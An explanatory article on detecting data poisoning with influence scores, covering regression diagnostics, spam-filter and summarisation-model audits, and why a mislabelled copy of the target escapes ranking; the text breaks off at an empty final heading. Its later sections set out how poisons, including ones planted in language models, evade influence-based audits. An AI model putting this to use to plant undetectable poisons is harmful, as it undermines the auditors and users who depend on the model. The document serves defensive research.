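# Detecting Data Poisoning with Influence Scores, and the Simple Poisons They Miss

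## What an influence score measures

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model behaves differently after training. An influence score estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had been left out. Statisticians developed such scores in the 1970s to find data points that distort a regression. Auditors of training data now use them to look for planted examples, reasoning that an example that changed the model's behaviour should have a large score. This reasoning can fail even in simple cases. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) showed in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that the standard score underestimates the effect of one of the simplest poisons, a copy of the attacked input with the wrong label. They also showed that a correction requiring little computation makes the estimate much more accurate.

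### The attacker and the auditor

A spam filter sorts emails into two classes, +1 for legitimate and −1 for spam. An attacker wants it to let through one particular spam email, the target, so the trained model must classify the target as +1 even though its true label is −1. The attacker cannot change the model directly, but can add labeled emails, called poisons, to the training set.

It is often not hard to get points into a training set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who leave corrupted data on the web for a bot to collect, and others who send samples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. In the paper's terms, the spam case is a targeted attack, because the attacker cares about one input and would prefer the filter to work normally on everything else. An untargeted attack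 degrades the model across many inputs. The spam attack needs nothing more from the attacker after training, unlike a backdoor attack, in which the planted behaviour appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

Poisoning just a few training images can be enough to change a classifier's prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, attacked a network that classified images as dogs or fish. Only its top layer was trained on the 1,800 training images. For each of 591 test images that the network classified correctly, they tried to make it misclassify the image by changing one training image too slightly for anyone to see. This worked for 335 test images (57%). Changing two training images worked for 77%, and changing ten worked for all but one.

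The auditor has the whole training set and the trained model, and can therefore compute the model's prediction and loss on any point. Sometimes the auditor also knows of a bad prediction, because somebody noticed that the target email got through. The auditor does not know how the attacker made the poisons or how many there are, and there may be none. Searching for signs of one particular attack could therefore miss poisons made another way. But the auditor can ask what the model would have done without any given training point, regardless of who put it there.

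### Training as a balance of gradients

To answer that question it helps to be exact about training. Write θ for the model's parameters, the list of numbers that training adjusts. Each training point i consists of an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, and has a loss ℓᵢ(θ) that is small when the model with parameters θ fits the point and large when it does not. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that make the total as small as possible:

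θ̂ = the θ that minimises ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)

Logistic regression is a natural choice for the spam filter. The model computes xᵀθ, a weighted sum of the email's features, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive. The loss is log(1 + exp(−y xᵀθ)), which is close to zero when xᵀθ is large in magnitude and has the same sign as the label y, and keeps growing as xᵀθ grows larger with the opposite sign. Training often also penalizes large parameters, which adds one more term to the total loss being minimized.

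The gradient of point i, written gᵢ, is the vector of slopes of ℓᵢ with respect to each parameter at θ̂. It points in the direction in which that point's loss rises fastest. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, also at θ̂. It describes how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from the minimum in any direction.

At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients from all the training points sum to zero. Removing a point upsets this balance, so the parameters shift until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. The shift is small where the loss curves steeply but can be large where it is nearly flat.

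The removal effect is the actual change in the fitted parameters when a point is removed, θ̂ without the point minus θ̂ with it. An auditor can always find it by deleting the point and retraining, but this takes one training run per point. An attacker may also have planted several points, so the auditor may need to test groups, and a set of only 1,000 points contains 499,500 pairs. Auditors therefore need a method that takes less computation.

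### Deriving the score

Deleting a training point can be treated as gradually lowering its weight from 1 to 0. If each point has a weight wᵢ, training minimises w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ). Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and changing one weight to 0 removes that point. In between, the trained parameters θ̂(w) are a smooth function of the weights, so they can be differentiated with respect to them.

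Whatever the weights are, the weighted gradients cancel at the minimum:

w₁∇ℓ₁(θ̂(w)) + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ(θ̂(w)) = 0

Since the left side is zero for every choice of weights, its derivative with respect to wᵢ is zero as well. The weight wᵢ enters in two ways. It multiplies point i's own gradient, which contributes gᵢ. It also moves θ̂, which changes all the gradients at once, and the rate at which the summed gradient changes with θ is exactly the Hessian. At the point where all weights equal 1, this gives

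gᵢ + H · (dθ̂/dwᵢ) = 0, and so dθ̂/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ

Deleting the point lowers its weight from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Multiplying the derivative by −1 gives the influence function:

IFᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ

This is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that estimates how the parameters would change if the model were retrained without point i.

Four numbers are enough to see it work. Suppose the data are 2, 4, 4 and 10, and the "model" is a single parameter θ with loss ½(θ − y)² for each number y. Training finds the mean, 5. The gradient of the last point is 5 − 10 = −5, and the Hessian is 4, one unit of curvature per point. The influence function is −5/4, so it predicts that the mean will fall by 1.25 when the 10 goes. The mean of the other three is in fact 3.33, a fall of 1.67. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size but comes up short, because it follows the tangent at full weight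 all the way down to zero, while the true curve gets steeper as the weight shrinks. Put differently, the formula divides by the curvature of all four points when only three remain. (An estimate that also updates the Hessian, the Newton step, would divide by 3 and be exactly right.)

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, that training has reached the minimum, and that the total loss is bowl-shaped around that minimum, so that H has an inverse. Logistic regression with a small penalty satisfies all three assumptions. Deep networks generally do not, and for large ones H is too big to write out, so their scores have to be approximated.

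In return, the auditor can score every training point with very little computation, by inverting H once and computing one gradient per point. The estimated effect of removing a group of points is the sum of their individual scores. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that this matters for search because the group of a given size with the largest estimated effect consists of the points with the largest individual scores.

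The sign and scale of the score depend on how it is defined. Rubinstein and Hopkins define it as the predicted effect of removing a point, which is the natural choice for an auditor considering deletions. Koh and Liang measure the effect of giving a point slightly more weight, so their formula has a minus sign in front. They also average the losses rather than summing them as Rubinstein and Hopkins do, which makes their Hessian smaller by a factor of n. Multiplying their result by −1/n gives H⁻¹gᵢ.

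### From the parameters to one prediction

A list of parameter changes is not yet much use to somebody worried about one email. But any quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters, call it f(θ), changes by approximately its own gradient times the parameter change. That is the chain rule, and it gives the estimated effect of removing point i on f:

∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The auditor picks f to suit the question. If f is the loss on the target, the result is the estimated change in that loss. If f is the filter's raw output on the target, xₜᵀθ with xₜ for the target's features, then ∇f is just xₜ and for logistic regression the whole thing becomes

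−yᵢ · qᵢ · (xₜᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability that the trained model gives to the opposite of point i's label. Suppose training point i is an email with label +1 and features much like the target's. The last factor is then typically positive, and the score comes out negative: without this email the filter's output on the target would drop, towards the correct answer of −1. Points with that sign and a large size are the ones to look at.

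The factor qᵢ gives more influence to points that the model fits badly. The factor xₜᵀH⁻¹xᵢ measures similarity, with H⁻¹ giving more weight to directions in which the training data vary little, because few other points constrain the model there. Koh and Liang tested the effect of H⁻¹ on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left H⁻¹ out of the formula for a test image of a 7, every training 7 looked helpful and every 1 looked harmful. When they included it, many of the harmful training images were 7s. Searching only for the training examples nearest to the target would miss these.

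The sign of a score also depends on the choice of f. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the loss at the label the model predicted, right or wrong, and sets the sign so that a positive score means removing the point would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. In the spam case, the model wrongly predicts +1, so a poison that supports this prediction has a positive score. The same poison has a negative score if the score measures the effect of removal on the loss at the true label, −1, because removing the poison would lower that loss. An auditor with unfamiliar code can check the sign convention by deleting one high-scoring point, retraining, and seeing which way the prediction for the target moved.

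Influence scores can help trace a known bad prediction to the training examples behind it. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three who had and one who had not, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. They picked one of these misjudged children and scored every training patient's influence on that prediction. Each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient on the list. The three readmitted children had strongly negative scores, meaning that the model would have done better on the test child without them, and the fourth had a strongly positive score. Inspecting the model's coefficients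 had not helped, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child. This was a fairly easy case, because the four children shared a feature that almost nobody else in the data had, and nobody had tried to hide them.

Even without a known bad prediction, the auditor can estimate each training point's self-influence, which is how the model's prediction or loss on that point would change if the model were trained without it.

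### Residual and leverage

Self-influence is easiest to understand in least squares, the method that fits a linear model by minimising squared errors. Take the loss ½(yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)². The residual eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ̂ is the label minus the model's prediction. The gradient works out as −eᵢxᵢ, the Hessian is the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over all training points, and the estimated effect of removing point i on its own prediction is

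xᵢᵀ IFᵢ = −hᵢ eᵢ, with hᵢ = xᵢᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ

The number hᵢ is the point's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1. If the label yᵢ is raised by one unit and the model is refit, its prediction at xᵢ rises by hᵢ. When the leverage is near 0, the prediction depends almost entirely on the other points, and when it is near 1, the prediction is close to the label itself. In the example of the four numbers, each point has leverage 1/4 and the 10 has residual 5, and their product is the 1.25 that the influence function gave.

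Leverage depends only on the inputs, not the labels. Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes on regression, shows that a point gains leverage as it moves away from the centre of the data, and gains it faster in directions where the other points vary little. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients in the model. So a model with 100 coefficients and 10,000 training points has an average leverage of 0.01, while one with 100 coefficients and 200 points has an average of 0.5, which means that changing a typical point's label shifts the model's prediction for that point by half as much.

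A point needs both a residual and some leverage to distort a fit. In an example from the same notes, a line fitted to a cloud of points has a slope of 1.96. Adding a point with ordinary coordinates that lies well off the line lowers the slope to 1.69, while adding one far outside the cloud but along the line raises it only to 2.00.

*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) examined how residual and leverage trade off. Cook measured how far the fitted coefficients move when one point is removed, and derived a formula that gives the exact answer for least squares from the point's residual and leverage in the original fit, without refitting. By this measure, a point with leverage 0.9 and a residual of one standard error moves the fit as far as a point with leverage 0.25 and a residual of more than five standard errors. Screening for large residuals would catch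 only the second point.

Cook also tried the measure on a well-known set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, but removing 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, changed the fit most. Cook noted that 1951 had neither the largest residual nor the highest leverage, and stood out only when the two were combined.

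### From robust statistics to machine learning

The derivative behind the score is older than Cook's paper. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace its precursors to work by Richard von Mises in the 1940s and to John Tukey's jackknife of 1958, which recomputes an estimate with data left out to judge how uncertain it is. In 1972 Louis Jaeckel, at Bell Laboratories, replaced the deletion with an infinitesimal change in a point's weight. His "infinitesimal jackknife" is the influence function under another name. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, reached the same derivative by studying how sensitive an estimator is to small disturbances in the data, which is close to what an auditor of poisoned data wants to know.

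Regression diagnostics then made the idea routine. Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981) extended them from least squares to logistic regression. Pregibon remarked that, with a well-designed program, they were "essentially 'free for the asking'" once the model had been fitted. Data sets were small at the time. In one of the standard papers, Cook and Sanford Weisberg (1980) worked with 24 points and 10 parameters.

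Koh and Liang's 2017 paper brought the method into modern machine learning, mostly by showing how to compute the scores without writing out the Hessian. They tested the scores on a classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. For a test image that the model got wrong, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores, retrained the model without each one in turn, and found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. That model had about seven training images per parameter, so the average leverage was low. Rubinstein and Hopkins made similar comparisons in 2025 with fewer training points per parameter, and found that the fewer there were, the more the influence function underestimated the true effect.

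## Ranking training data and flagging suspects

Scoring a training set gives the auditor one number per training point. To get from those numbers to a decision about what to delete, the auditor goes through roughly these steps:

1. Choose the quantity f to explain, such as the filter's output on one email.
2. Score every training point by its estimated effect on f.
3. Rank the points by score.
4. Set a cut-off and treat the points above it as suspects.
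5. Inspect the suspects, by hand or with a second automatic test.
6. Remove the ones that look planted, or correct their labels.
7. Retrain on the remaining data.
8. Check that the bad behaviour has gone and that the model still does its ordinary work.

For step 2, Koh and Liang compute the vector s = H⁻¹∇f(θ̂) once, after which the score of each training point is just sᵀgᵢ.

Steps 7 and 8 are needed because a score only estimates what retraining would show. Deleting many points can flip a borderline prediction regardless of which points they are, so the auditor should also retrain with the same number of points deleted at random, and compare the results. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, made this comparison on ordinary images with no attack. They deleted the training images that ranked highest for one test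 image, retrained 20 networks, and counted how many misclassified the test image. Deleting by influence produced clearly more errors than deleting at random. Networks need several runs because their results vary between runs, but logistic regression with a small penalty needs only one because it has a single minimum.

### Which quantity to explain

The auditor is in the best position when someone has reported a bad prediction, because f can then be the model's output on that input. This suits targeted poisons, even a single one, because f is what the attacker wanted to change. But someone has to notice the error, and if the attacker needs only one email to get through, there may be no second error to notice.

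Knowing the target doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs and 150 images of handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". These networks classified every test zero as an aeroplane, whereas networks trained without the 150 images were split almost evenly between the two classes. With a test zero as the known target, they ranked the training images by four kinds of influence score. None of the four consistently put planted zeros in the top five places, and influence functions put frogs there. The networks had fitted the planted zeros so closely that these images had tiny gradients and therefore tiny scores.

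An auditor who has no reported error to start from can list the inputs an attacker might care about and treat each one as a possible target. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for inputs with unusually many highly influential training points, since an unattacked prediction tends to have many weak influences and few strong ones. They then delete only the points that strongly influence a suspected target, so unusual points that help with other predictions stay in the data.

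If the auditor has some data with trustworthy labels, f can be the average loss on that data. A training point is then suspicious if removing it should lower the loss. People tried this on spam filters before influence functions were common in machine learning. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) describes an early defence that retrained the model without each example and discarded the examples that had made it worse. It worked against some attacks but took one training run per example. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) describes a variant that trains a model on the noisy data, finds which of 500 correctly labelled points the model gets wrong, and traces those errors back to the training set.

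Validation loss suits poisons that damage many predictions, but it is a poor choice for a targeted poison, which is meant to change only the prediction on its target. Even if an auditor's 1,000 validation emails happen to include the target, correctly labelled, its loss gets only a thousandth of the weight in the average. The poison's small accidental effects on the other 999 emails can easily outweigh the effect on the target.

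Self-influence needs no extra data and no reported error. With each point's own loss as f, the score is

gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ, which for logistic regression equals qᵢ² · (xᵢᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ)

As before, qᵢ is the probability the model gives to the opposite of the point's label. The score is never negative, because removing a point can't improve the model's fit to that point. Mislabelled points tend to score high. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that the rest of the data supports a clean point's label, while the model's parameters have to shift to fit a wrong one. Ranking by training loss would use only qᵢ and leave out the second factor, which is closely related to leverage.

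Koh and Liang tested self-influence in 2017 on 4,147 emails from the Enron spam dataset. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails, trained a logistic regression, and simulated a reviewer who works down the ranking and corrects each flipped label. They repeated this 40 times with different emails flipped. The reviewer found the flipped labels faster by following self-influence than by starting with the highest training losses or checking emails at random. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports a similar test on handwritten digits, in which 10% of the training images received random labels. Checking the top 20% of the ranking was enough to find over 80% of the wrong labels. (That ranking used a slightly different score, which the influence function followed closely.)

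These tests simulate careless labelling by placing hundreds of wrong labels at random. They suggest that self-influence is suited to detecting poisons with wrong labels, at least when there are many of them. They give less reason to expect it to detect an attack that alters the inputs and leaves the labels correct. Rare but legitimate examples also score high, such as the only legitimate Portuguese email in the data.

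### Sign and cut-off

The auditor can rank points by signed score, with the most harmful first, or by the score's absolute size. When the target is known, the sign is useful because only points that pushed the prediction towards the wrong answer can be the poisons the auditor is looking for. In Koh and Liang's hospital example, an auditor using the signed ranking would flag only the three readmitted children, while one using the absolute ranking would also flag the fourth child, whose record helped the prediction.

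An absolute ranking makes more sense when the auditor doesn't know which direction is harmful or doesn't trust the estimated sign. But it also flags the clean points that help the model most, and deleting those harms the model, so the auditor needs to inspect the flagged points carefully before deleting any.

The simplest cut-off rule is to flag a fixed share of the data, such as the top 20%. This flags points even when there has been no attack, so a clean set of 10,000 points would produce 2,000 false positives. Paudice and colleagues describe the same problem in an earlier defence that required the user to state in advance what fraction of the data was bad. A wrong figure hurt its performance significantly, especially when there was no attack. The cut-off is easier to choose when the target is known, because the auditor can delete points in ranked order and retrain until the prediction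 changes.

With a statistical threshold, the number of suspects depends on the data and can be zero. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) propose a score that could support such a threshold for models whose training involves chance. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of two images, and one image's influence score changed greatly. They therefore ask whether deleting a point changes the result by more than chance would. In principle, one could train the model many times with the point and many times without it, recording the loss on the target each time. If both sets of losses form bell curves of the same width, μ is the signed distance between their centres, in standard deviations. When μ is near zero, nobody could tell from the loss whether the point had been in the training data. Training hundreds of times would take far too much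 computation, so they estimate μ from gradients recorded during a single run.

Whatever the test, the threshold has to account for the number of points. If a harmless point has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing the threshold by chance, about 500 of 10,000 harmless points will cross it. To expect only one false alarm, the auditor has to raise the threshold from 1.6 standard deviations to about 3.7. Even then, crossing it means only that a point has a real effect on the model, as many honest points do.

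### An audit of summarisation models

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, carried out most of this procedure on language models that summarise documents. They used nine models, from the small T5 to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and six datasets of news, encyclopaedic and scientific text. The attacker changes some of the summaries used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, but not the documents. They tested four kinds of poisoned summary: those with the opposite sentiment to the document, those with toxic language, those with one fact changed, and those that portray a demographic group in a skewed way. In one example of the first kind, a model trained on a news dataset with 10% of its data poisoned summarised a report of a deadly earthquake as good news, with thousands of people enjoying a night of camping.

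They computed each training pair's influence on the loss on 1,000 clean validation documents, using DataInf, which replaces the inverse Hessian with an approximation that is faster to calculate. They averaged the results into one score per pair, ranked the pairs by absolute score, and kept the top 20%.

The suspects next went through a semantic filter with one check for each kind of poison:

- A sentiment classifier compares the summary with its document and flags a complete reversal.
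- A safety classifier, LlamaGuard, flags toxic summaries.
- A consistency model, AlignScore, flags summaries that the document doesn't support.
- A count of negative descriptions near mentions of each demographic group flags large differences between groups.

A suspect that failed any one check counted as a detected poison.

Thota and Nilizadeh report that when 10% of the data was poisoned, the top 20% of the ranking held 80–88% of the sentiment and toxicity poisons and 75–83% of the factual and bias poisons. Their detailed results, averaged over datasets and training-set sizes, are a little lower, at 76–86% and 71–81% respectively. After the filter, precision was 86–96% and recall was 84–94%, depending on the model and the kind of poison.

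For every model and every kind of poison, the reported recall after filtering is higher than the share of poisons that reached the filter. This should be impossible, because the filter can only discard suspects. For BART with sentiment poisons, for example, 86% of the poisons were in the top 20%, but recall after the filter was 93%. The recall figures may count only the poisons that reached the filter. In that case, the share of all poisons caught would be the product of the two numbers, which is 80% in this example and between about 60% and 80% across all models and kinds of poison. That would still be a useful result, but the published recall is best read as an upper limit.

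Most of the precision comes from the filter. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the top 20% holds 80% of the poisons, only 40% of the suspects are poisons. The filter raises this to around 90% because its designers knew which four kinds of poison to look for.

Thota and Nilizadeh also tested an attacker who knows about the ranking and spreads the poisons evenly over high, medium and low influence. Average recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. This casts doubt on their suggestion that an auditor with no clean validation data could build some from the training points with the lowest influence, since an attacker who can make low-influence poisons could get them into that validation data.

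The researchers' main remedy was "unlearning", which adjusts the trained model's parameters in the direction that raises its loss on the detected poisons. By their measure, this undid 85.3% of the poisoned behaviour in 14 minutes, while deleting the detected poisons and retraining undid all of it in 18. For the larger language models, unlearning took about eight minutes, compared with several hours for retraining. But for an audit, retraining has the advantage of showing what the model would have learned without the suspects.

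### The base rate

How far such results apply to another attack depends heavily on the number of poisons. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training points are poisons, and the 2,000 top-ranked points include 85% of them. The auditor then has 850 poisons and 1,150 clean points, a precision of 42.5%. Picking 2,000 points at random would give a precision of about 10%, so the ranking makes the search about four times as productive.

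Now suppose only one of the 10,000 examples is a poison. With the same cut-off, the best possible outcome is one poison among 2,000 suspects, a precision of 0.05%. That is still five times the 0.01% expected from a random choice. The precision is low because poisons are so rare, even though the ranking is no worse than before.

| | 1,000 poisons in 10,000 | 1 poison in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons in the top 2,000 | 850 | 1 at best |
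| Clean points in the top 2,000 | 1,150 | 1,999 |
| Precision | 42.5% | 0.05% |
| Precision of a random choice | 10% | 0.01% |

Some common measures hide this. In the case with one poison, the auditor has caught 100% of the poisons and wrongly flagged only 20% of the clean points, which sounds good. Hammoudeh and Lowd's poisons were also greatly outnumbered, so they judged their rankings by precision and recall.

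A second filter helps, but less than its precision on data with many poisons suggests. Suppose it flags 765 of the 850 poisons, and 90% of what it flags is poison. Then it also flags 85 of the 1,150 clean points, or about 7%. If it makes errors at the same rate when there is only one poison, it will flag about 148 clean points, plus the poison if it catches it. Somebody could read 149 emails in an afternoon. But with a million training points, the same proportions would leave almost 15,000 to read, and a filter made for other kinds of poison might have discarded the one that matters.

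Arithmetic is not the only reason why success against 1,000 poisons is weak evidence that a method would catch a single one. A recall of 85% is an average, and an attacker who needs only one poison can try to make it resemble the 15% that were missed. A thousand poisons with a common purpose also change the model's general behaviour, so they can affect the average loss on validation data, while a single targeted poison may have no visible effect on it. Finally, an audit that misses a lone poison leaves the attack intact, but one that misses part of a large group can still succeed. Thota and Nilizadeh's retrained models showed none of the poisoned behaviour even though the detection step had missed some poisons.

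An auditor who has time to examine only 20 of the 10,000 points will catch a lone poison only if it ranks in the top 0.2%, and a modest error in its score can be enough to keep it out. This is a real risk with the mislabelled copy of the target that Rubinstein and Hopkins studied, which is a natural choice for an attacker who can insert only one poison.

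## Why a mislabelled copy of the target scores low

The attacker adds a copy of the target to the training set with the label they want the model to predict. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe this as a way to flip the prediction on a single test example. In the spam case, the attacker could send the email to their own account and mark it as legitimate. This takes no optimisation and no access to the model, whereas Koh and Liang had to calculate how each small change would move the prediction in their attack on images. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the auditor looks for poisons.

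A mislabelled copy of the target can have a very large impact on the model, but its influence score can shrink as that impact grows. Many defences assume that such a point will stand out. Thota and Nilizadeh examined only the top 20% of their ranking because they expected poisons to have a disproportionate impact on the model.

### The fitted residual and the deleted residual

The reason is easiest to see in a filter fitted by least squares, which treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers and minimises the squared errors. Let m be the prediction for the target when the model is trained without the poison, and let e be the poison's label minus m, which statisticians call the deleted residual. The residual used so far, which comes from the model trained on all the data, is the fitted residual, r.

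Suppose for a moment that the poison's label were m. The model trained without the poison would already fit it exactly, so the poison's gradient would be zero and adding it would change nothing. Now raise the label from m to its actual value, a change of e. The leverage h is the amount by which the prediction rises for each unit added to the label, so the prediction rises by he:

prediction with the poison = m + he

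r = e − he = (1 − h)e

Removing the poison returns the prediction to m, so the true removal effect has size he. The influence function multiplies the leverage h by the fitted residual r, which gives hr = h(1 − h)e. This estimate is 1 − h times the true effect, so it is too small.

| Leverage h | Fitted residual | True effect of removal | Influence function | Share of the effect captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
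| 0.1 | 0.9e | 0.1e | 0.09e | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5e | 0.5e | 0.25e | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1e | 0.9e | 0.09e | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.01e | 0.99e | 0.0099e | 1% |

The true effect keeps growing with leverage, but the estimate peaks at h = 0.5 and then falls towards zero. The estimate is the same at h = 0.9 as at h = 0.1, although the true effect is nine times as large. The estimate falls because a poison with high leverage pulls the prediction so close to its own label that almost no residual is left, and the gradient shrinks with the residual.

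The Hessian also explains the error. Removing the poison moves the parameters in the direction H⁻¹x, where x is the poison's input, and the poison supplies a share h of the curvature in that direction. If h is 0.9, only a tenth of the curvature remains after deletion, so the parameters move ten times as far as the influence function predicts. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) gives a more general version that also covers models whose number of parameters grows with the number of training points. The effect of removing a point again depends on its gradient in the full model and on the Hessian of the other points, up to an error that vanishes as the training set grows.

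### One poison in the spam filter

Suppose the filter trained without the poison predicts the target's true label, −1. The poison has label +1, so e = 2, and its leverage is 0.9. Adding the poison raises the prediction by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, to +0.8, and the email gets through.

The auditor sees only the poisoned model, where the poison's fitted residual is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the poison would lower the prediction by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, to +0.62. Retraining without the poison actually gives −1, but an auditor relying on the estimate would conclude that the email would still get through and that the poison wasn't responsible.

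*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) proves that the influence of a training point on a prediction equals the point's residual times the prediction's response to a change in the point's label. The influence function therefore estimates the effect of deleting a point as the effect of changing its label to the model's current prediction. Here that means changing the label from +1 to +0.8, which has little effect. In least squares, deleting the point is actually equivalent to changing its label to the prediction of the model trained without it, which here is −1.

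Influence scores are also a poor guide to what would happen if the auditor corrected a label instead of deleting the point. Geertsema and Geertsema tested this on a small network that predicts Californian house prices. They raised the recorded values of the most expensive districts by between 5% and 50% and retrained. The response to labels, calculated without retraining, predicted the changes with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, while influence reached at most 0.27. They point out that influence was never meant to measure the effect of changing labels, but people do use it that way.

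The attack succeeds only if the copy's leverage h is above 0.5, because the prediction for the target is −1 + 2h and must be positive for the email to get through. The influence function also starts to fall at 0.5. Its forecast for the prediction after the copy is removed is −1 + 2h², which is negative when h is below about 0.71. So when h is between 0.5 and about 0.71, the attack succeeds and the influence function still correctly predicts that removing the copy would fix the error. Above that range, it wrongly predicts that the email would still get through.

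Less leverage is enough if the target is close to the boundary between the classes. If the clean model predicts only −0.2, a poison with leverage just above 1/6 flips the prediction, and the influence function captures over 80% of its effect. The dangerous case for the auditor is a target that the clean model would have classified confidently and correctly, because a single copy can then succeed only if it has high leverage. (If the attacker adds several copies, removing any one of them really does change little, which is a separate problem.)

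### Why the ranking changes

If the scores underestimated every effect by the same factor, the ranking would not change. In the earlier example, the four numbers all had leverage 1/4, so each score was three quarters of the true effect and the order was correct. If all leverages lie between 0.01 and 0.02, every score is within 2% of the true effect, and only points that are almost tied can change order.

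The ranking goes wrong when leverage differs widely between points. Suppose the spam example also includes a clean email with a fitted residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.3. Its cross-leverage with the target is 0.2, meaning that raising the email's label by one unit would raise the target's prediction by 0.2. The influence function estimates the email's effect on the target as 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The true effect is this estimate divided by 1 minus the email's leverage, or 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286.

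| | Influence function | True effect of removal | Target's prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled copy | 0.18 | 1.8 | −1 |
| Clean email | 0.20 | 0.286 | +0.51 |

The clean email ranks first, although the poison's true effect is more than six times as large. The score keeps 70% of the clean email's effect but only 10% of the poison's, so the clean email ranks higher whenever its true effect is more than a seventh of the poison's. If an auditor deletes the top-ranked email and retrains, the target still gets through.

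When the target is known, the poison can drop only so far in the ranking. In least squares, the target's squared cross-leverages with all the other training points add up to at most h(1 − h), which is 0.09 here. A clean email with a residual of 1 needs a cross-leverage above 0.18 to outrank the poison, and at most two emails can have one that large. An auditor who reads the top 20 would therefore still find the poison, provided no clean residual is much larger than 1. If the poison's leverage is 0.99, up to 25 clean emails with a residual of 1 can outrank it, and at 0.999, up to 250 can.

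An auditor who doesn't know the target has no such protection. In least squares, a point's self-influence score for its own loss is r²h, so the small residual is squared. The poison's score is 0.2² × 0.9 = 0.036. Removing the poison would raise its loss (half the squared error) from 0.02 to 2, so the score is less than 2% of the actual increase. A clean email with leverage 0.1 and a residual of 0.6 gets the same score. In a model with 1,000 coefficients and 10,000 training emails, 0.1 is the average leverage, so every clean email with average leverage and a residual above 0.6 would rank above the poison.

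In 2019, Koh and three colleagues found that influence functions usually underestimated the effects of removing groups of training points but put the groups in roughly the right order. They didn't establish why. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that the order is roughly right when most points need a similar correction, as they would in random data. They also found that influence functions ordered the groups wrongly in a task of telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, because they underestimated groups chosen in different ways by different amounts. A mislabelled copy with high leverage among ordinary emails can be misranked for the same reason, since it needs a different correction from the other emails.

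### An old distinction in statistics

Statisticians knew long before this attack that a point can have a small fitted residual and a large deleted one. The PRESS statistic, which Rubinstein and Hopkins list among the classical methods in their 2026 paper, dates from 1974. It sums a regression's squared deleted residuals, because the fitted ones understate the model's error on new data.

The deleted residual is r/(1 − h), so computing it takes no retraining. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) use this identity to study how easily an outsider can tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The outsider looks at the loss on that record, which in least squares is (1 − h)² times what it would be if the record had been left out. With leverage 0.9, being in the training data cuts the loss to a hundredth.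 Dorseuil et al. find that the most exposed records combine unusual features with a label that is hard to predict, as does a mislabelled copy of an unusual email.

The same denominator appears in the exact formula for the effect of deleting one point from a least-squares fit. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) gives the change in the coefficients as (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where X is the table of all the inputs and xᵢ, rᵢ and hᵢ are the deleted point's inputs, residual and leverage. It traces the formula to work by Cook and others around 1980. Geertsema and Geertsema cite Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book for the version for predictions, in which the change is the cross-leverage times the fitted residual, divided by 1 minus the deleted point's leverage. The influence function is the same formula without the denominator, and omitting it makes little difference when leverage is low.

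### When leverage is high

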